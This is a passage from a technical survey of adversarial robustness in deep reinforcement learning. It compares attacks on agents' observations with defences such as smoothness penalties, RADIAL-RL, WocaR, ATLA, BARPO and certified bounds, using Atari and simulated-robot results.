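R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the behaviour is identical and 1 when there is no overlap. If an attacker can hardly change the policy's behaviour in any state, the loss of return must be small.

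The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, K is 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the loss cannot exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if D stays below about 0.01 in every state. For a DQN, D is 1 whenever the preferred action changes, so one vulnerable state makes the bound uninformative.

Training also replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits. For a PPO agent whose actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance matrix C, the penalty is

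½ Σₛ max (μ(x) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(s)), with each maximum over x in B(s).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions, which gives an upper limit on D. The trainer can search for the worst x with noisy gradient steps, or use a convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the penalty across all of B(s).

For a DQN, the penalty concerns only the preferred action a* for the clean observation:

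Σₛ max{ max [Q(x, a) − Q(x, a*)], −c }, where the inner maximum is over x in B(s) and all actions a other than a*.

It falls as a* gains a larger lead over the alternatives, and stops falling once the lead reaches c. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Atari games with ε = 1/255. The table shows the average return without an attack, then under ten-step PGD:

| DQN training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
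|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308.4 / 56.4 |
| Attacks on half of the frames | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126.0 / 9.4 |
| Penalty, with PGD for the search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245.2 / 1,006.0 |

The penalty preserved most of the return under attack and reduced it very little when there was no attack. It also helped PPO agents. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 observed features, the penalised agent had a return of 6,624 without an attack and at least 6,074 under five attacks, compared with 5,271 and 884 for ordinary PPO.

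Adversarial training did very badly on the robots. Hopper's return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, and to 6 when they attacked all of them. However, their training attack lowered the critic's estimate V(x), an objective they criticise elsewhere in the paper, so the result doesn't show that training against a better attack must fail.

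### Training against bounds on the output

PGD can miss a harmful observation, so some defences calculate limits that hold for every observation within the budget. Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit in the network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ and each input can change by up to ε, the unit's value can change by at most (0.6 + 0.4)ε. Later layers assume that each unit can take any value in its interval independently of the others. There may be no single input that produces all the extremes at once, so the limits are valid but can be much too wide.

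Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use these limits in a method called RADIAL-RL. The loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial one. For a DQN that takes action a in state s, the adversarial loss is the average of

Σ_y G(y) · max(0, Q_high(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½G(y)),

where G(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) is the amount by which a is better than an alternative y, and Q_high and Q_low are the limits on the Q-values. The second factor measures how far the intervals overlap, plus a safety margin.

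Suppose that "up" has a Q-value of 1.00, "down" has 0.60, and an attacker can shift either value by at most 0.25. The two ranges of possible values then overlap by 0.10, and the margin is 0.20, half the gap between the Q-values. The loss is the gap times the sum of the overlap and the margin, or 0.40 × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.12. If "down" had a value of 0.95, the overlap would grow to 0.45, but the loss would fall to about 0.024 because the gap would be only 0.05. Training therefore focuses on mistakes that would greatly reduce reward rather than on confusion between actions of similar value.

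A second version for PPO places an upper bound on the training loss under attack. It uses the lowest possible probability for actions that turned out better than expected, and the highest for those that turned out worse.

Oikarinen and colleagues also use the limits to estimate an agent's return under the strongest attack. At each step, they find every action an attacker might be able to induce and take the one the policy ranks lowest. This Greedy Worst-Case Reward needs no search over action sequences, but it can overestimate the worst return. In the earlier example with two losses, it would record a loss of 1 point instead of 10, because the policy rates entering state B as harmless.

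### Estimating the worst return, or training an opponent

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) includes a long-term estimate of this kind in training. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a method that estimates worst-case values and penalises changes in behaviour.

A trainer can learn a worst-case value by changing the target in Q-learning. The usual target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The worst-case target replaces the best next action with the lowest-valued one that an attacker could induce. In the two-cost example, "enter B" would then have a value of −10 instead of 0, and the agent would learn to avoid it.

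Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead train an opponent, using a method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). They hold the agent fixed while a second network learns to perturb its observations, then hold that network fixed while the agent learns to act well despite the perturbations. Repeating the two stages exposes the agent to attacks chosen for their long-term effect. An agent with memory may do better because two different true states can produce the same perturbed observation, and earlier observations can help tell them apart.

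### Returns on a common task

Li and colleagues tested several defences on simulated robots. They trained 17 PPO agents per method and reported the median performance, with returns averaged over 50 episodes. Their comparison includes ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimisation) but not ATLA. Both methods train the agent to maximise its return under the strongest attack the trainer can approximate.

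The next table shows results on Ant with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. MAD is the gradient attack that changes the agent's behaviour as much as possible, and the attacks in the last two columns learn to reduce the agent's return.

| Training | No attack | MAD | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,381 | 1,768 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| Penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
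| RADIAL-PPO | 4,358 | 4,205 | 2,364 | 3,261 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,069 | 3,689 | 1,868 | 1,830 |
| ARPO | 1,709 | 1,839 | 1,648 | 1,675 |

All four defences prevented the collapse that ordinary PPO suffered under the learned attacks. The penalised agent lost only 5% of its return under MAD but 56% under PA-AD, so testing it with MAD alone would have been misleading. The penalty limits the same change in behaviour that MAD tries to maximise, so the agent had in effect trained against MAD. Under the more damaging of the two learned attacks, it did no better than RADIAL-PPO.

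Li and colleagues also measure robustness as the proportion of the return that an attack removes. By that measure ARPO is easily the best on Ant, losing about 4%. But ARPO's return without an attack was already lower than the penalised agent's return under PA-AD. A robot that always stood still might look perfectly robust by this measure, so the returns themselves are more informative.

### Why a strong opponent can trap the agent

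ARPO reduced returns without an attack by between 32% and 72% across four tasks. Li and colleagues ask whether this cost is unavoidable.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that some problems have no policy that is best in every state under attack. In their three-state example, an attacker who swaps observations reduces the ordinary optimal policy's return to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward because its actions don't depend on its observations.

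Li and colleagues study problems in which a permitted perturbation never turns a state into one where a different action is best. The optimal policy then takes the right action under any permitted perturbation, so the best policy without an attack is also the best under attack. The condition fails in the grid with traps described earlier, where shifting the observed position by one cell was enough to make an optimal agent choose badly.

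If both kinds of training share the same best policy, the lower returns must come from how the agent searches for it. Policy-gradient training makes small changes that raise its objective, and stops where no small change helps. Li and colleagues prove that both ordinary training and ARPO approach such points, which need not be the best policy overall. They argue that the strongest attack creates more poor stopping points, because it sharply lowers the value of fragile policies that lie between robust ones. A hypothetical example with three neighbouring policies shows how:

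| Policy | Return without an attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C | 90 | 85 |

Ordinary training can improve a policy steadily from A through B to C. Training under the strongest attack stays at A because the first move towards B lowers the return, even though C is far better than A under attack too. In a simple problem that Li and colleagues mapped completely, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution like A.

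Their alternative, BARPO, trains against a less damaging opponent. The attacker changes the agent's action distribution as much as possible, as in MAD, instead of minimising its return. Unlike the penalty, BARPO doesn't punish the change itself, but trains the agent to earn a high return despite it. The full version, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary training objective. The table shows the lowest return under any of six attacks:

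| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 79 | 336 | −213 | −3,107 |
| Penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 993 | 426 | 1,327 | 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1,171 | 1,064 | 2,270 | 1,830 |
| ARPO | 1,001 | 1,270 | 1,079 | 1,648 |
| BAR-PPO | 1,340 | 2,699 | 3,181 | 2,825 |

BAR-PPO had the highest figure on every task, although its lead on Hopper was small. Without an attack, it earned 3,684 on Hopper and between 4,732 and 5,024 on the other tasks. Adding the ordinary objective to ARPO did not produce the same benefit. On Ant, the lowest return under attack was 1,185 for that version and 2,825 for BAR-PPO, so the weaker opponent seems to account for much of the improvement.

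Even so, the strongest attack still removed 64% of BAR-PPO's return on Hopper. Returns also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,192 for the Walker2d figure. Li and colleagues' theory does not guarantee that BARPO escapes poor stopping points, so the evidence for it comes mainly from these experiments.

### Keeping the task solvable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the training attack according to the agent's situation. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent and the agent can still recover. The same attack on the bridge would make crossing nearly impossible, however long the agent trained. A fixed budget is therefore likely to be too small in some places or too large in others.

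Their rule compares three values of an action a in state s. Let Q₀ be its value under the best policy without an attack, Q₁ its value under the strongest permitted attack, and Q_ξ its value under a proposed attack ξ. In the last two cases, the policy is the best one for an agent that has adapted to the attack. The attack is α-reward-preserving if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q₁(s, a) + α[Q₀(s, a) − Q₁(s, a)].

If Q₀ is 10, Q₁ is 2 and α is 0.3, the attack must leave at least 4.4 points attainable. Setting α to 0 allows the strongest attack, while setting it to 1 requires the task to remain as rewarding as it was without an attack.

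These values are unknown in large problems, so Schott and colleagues separate the direction of a perturbation from its size. They train a critic to estimate the return for each size and use these estimates to choose how strongly to attack at each step. The limit then depends on how good the estimates are.

α also affects which risks the agent learns to avoid. Under a worst-case attack of this kind, the agent prefers a safer action roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. With α = 0.3, a safer route that normally loses 2 points is worth taking if it gains more than about 0.86 points in the worst case. With α = 0.7, it would have to gain more than about 4.7 points.

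Schott and colleagues illustrate the effect in a grid with one goal and several cells that end the episode with a loss of 1 point. The attacker changes where the agent's moves lead, not what it observes. An agent planning for the strongest attack avoided the path to the goal, while one planning with α = 0.3 reached it. In their experiments with neural networks, intermediate values of α produced agents that withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes without losing performance when there was no attack. These agents outperformed agents trained with a fixed or randomly drawn attack size.

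If the permitted attacks are strong enough to destroy all reward everywhere, the rule preserves the original ranking of the actions. The agent can then learn to recover from misleading observations, but it has no reason to choose a safer route. The trainer still has to choose a sensible maximum attack budget.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certification methods prove that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a certain amount of damage. Testing cannot prove this, because a policy that earns a high return under every known attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

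The simplest certificates show that no attack can change a single decision, because the limits on the network's outputs guarantee that the preferred action keeps the highest output throughout B(s). Zhang and colleagues measured how often DQN agents' actions could be certified this way in Atari games with ε = 1/255. The rate was zero for ordinary agents. It was also zero for agents trained with the penalty and a PGD search, even though they scored a perfect 21 on Pong under attack. An action may fail certification only because the calculated limits are too wide.

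An episode is certified only if every decision in it is certified. If 99% of decisions were certified, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about ten uncertified decisions, and one changed action could lead to states that nobody has checked. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for training methods based on output limits, because these methods provide no certificates for unseen data.

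Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review several other approaches. CARRL chooses the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value within the budget. CROP averages the Q-values over observations with random noise added, which prevents the average from changing too abruptly. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and q₁ and q₂ are the averaged Q-values of the two best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard result for normal noise gives a safe ℓ2 radius of

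(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.6 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.013. For an Atari observation with 28,224 features, this covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 0.00008, less than a tenth of the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used in their attacks.

Other certificates cover the total reward. The agent acts on s + Δ, with fresh random noise Δ at every step, and the guarantee applies to this noisy agent rather than the original. The noise makes a small perturbation hard to distinguish from random variation, which limits how much the attacker can change the distribution of the agent's behaviour. Larger noise strengthens the guarantee but makes it harder for the agent to act well.

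Li, Panda and Xiang extend this approach to agents that avoid risk. They replace the expected return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where G is the discounted return of an episode and β is negative for a risk-averse agent. If G is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the expected return is 5, but this measure is about 3.8 with β = −0.1 and about 0.7 with β = −1. Their method calculates a lower limit on the measure for any attack that satisfies

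(Σₜ ‖δₜ‖ₚᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t, p is at least 1 and finite, and the sum covers an episode of fixed length. The whole episode shares one budget. With p = 2 and 1,000 steps, an attacker who perturbs every observation equally can use only about ε/32 on each.

An ℓ∞ attack on every observation needs a much larger shared budget. On Hopper, which has 11 features, changing every feature by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps gives a combined ℓ2 length of about 7.9. A certificate would have to hold at that value of ε to cover the attacks in the tables above.

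Li, Panda and Xiang also found that training with a different β from the one used for evaluation can improve the guarantee. In simulated control tasks and a problem about when to replace a machine, risk-averse training generally gave higher certified limits, especially with large perturbation budgets. The limits eventually fell as β became more negative, because the agents became too cautious to earn much reward.

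### Changes outside the budget

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objects to the definition of robustness behind most of these defences. Korkmaz argues that an agent made robust to perturbations within an ℓ∞ region can still be sensitive to other visual changes, so testing only against bounded noise is too narrow.

The defences offer no protection in principle against such changes. An agent trained with ε = 1/255 has a guarantee, at best, for shifts of one brightness level per value. Making the whole screen 5% brighter can change a value by nearly 13 levels, and shifting the picture by one pixel can also change values by far more than one level. The defences may also alter which changes an agent is sensitive to. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) examines this by comparing the spatial frequencies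 of the perturbations that affect ordinary and adversarially trained agents.

In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, B(s) can be any set of observations, not just an ℓ∞ region. It can include rotated or brightened versions of a frame, and their bound on the loss of return still applies. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise say that RADIAL-RL extends easily to rotations and changes in colour or brightness. However, their experiments focus on ℓ∞ perturbations, and the trainer must still know which changes to include.

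Some evidence also suggests that the two kinds of robustness can support each other. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their agents kept high rewards on unseen levels of ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, even under PGD with ε = 5/255. *Network Randomization* (2019) trained agents on randomly altered inputs to help them cope with unfamiliar environments, and this also made them more resistant to FGSM with ε = 0.01. Neither result is a direct answer to Korkmaz, because both tests of resistance to attack used small, bounded perturbations. That would require testing hardened and ordinary agents on the same rotations, shifts and changes in brightness.
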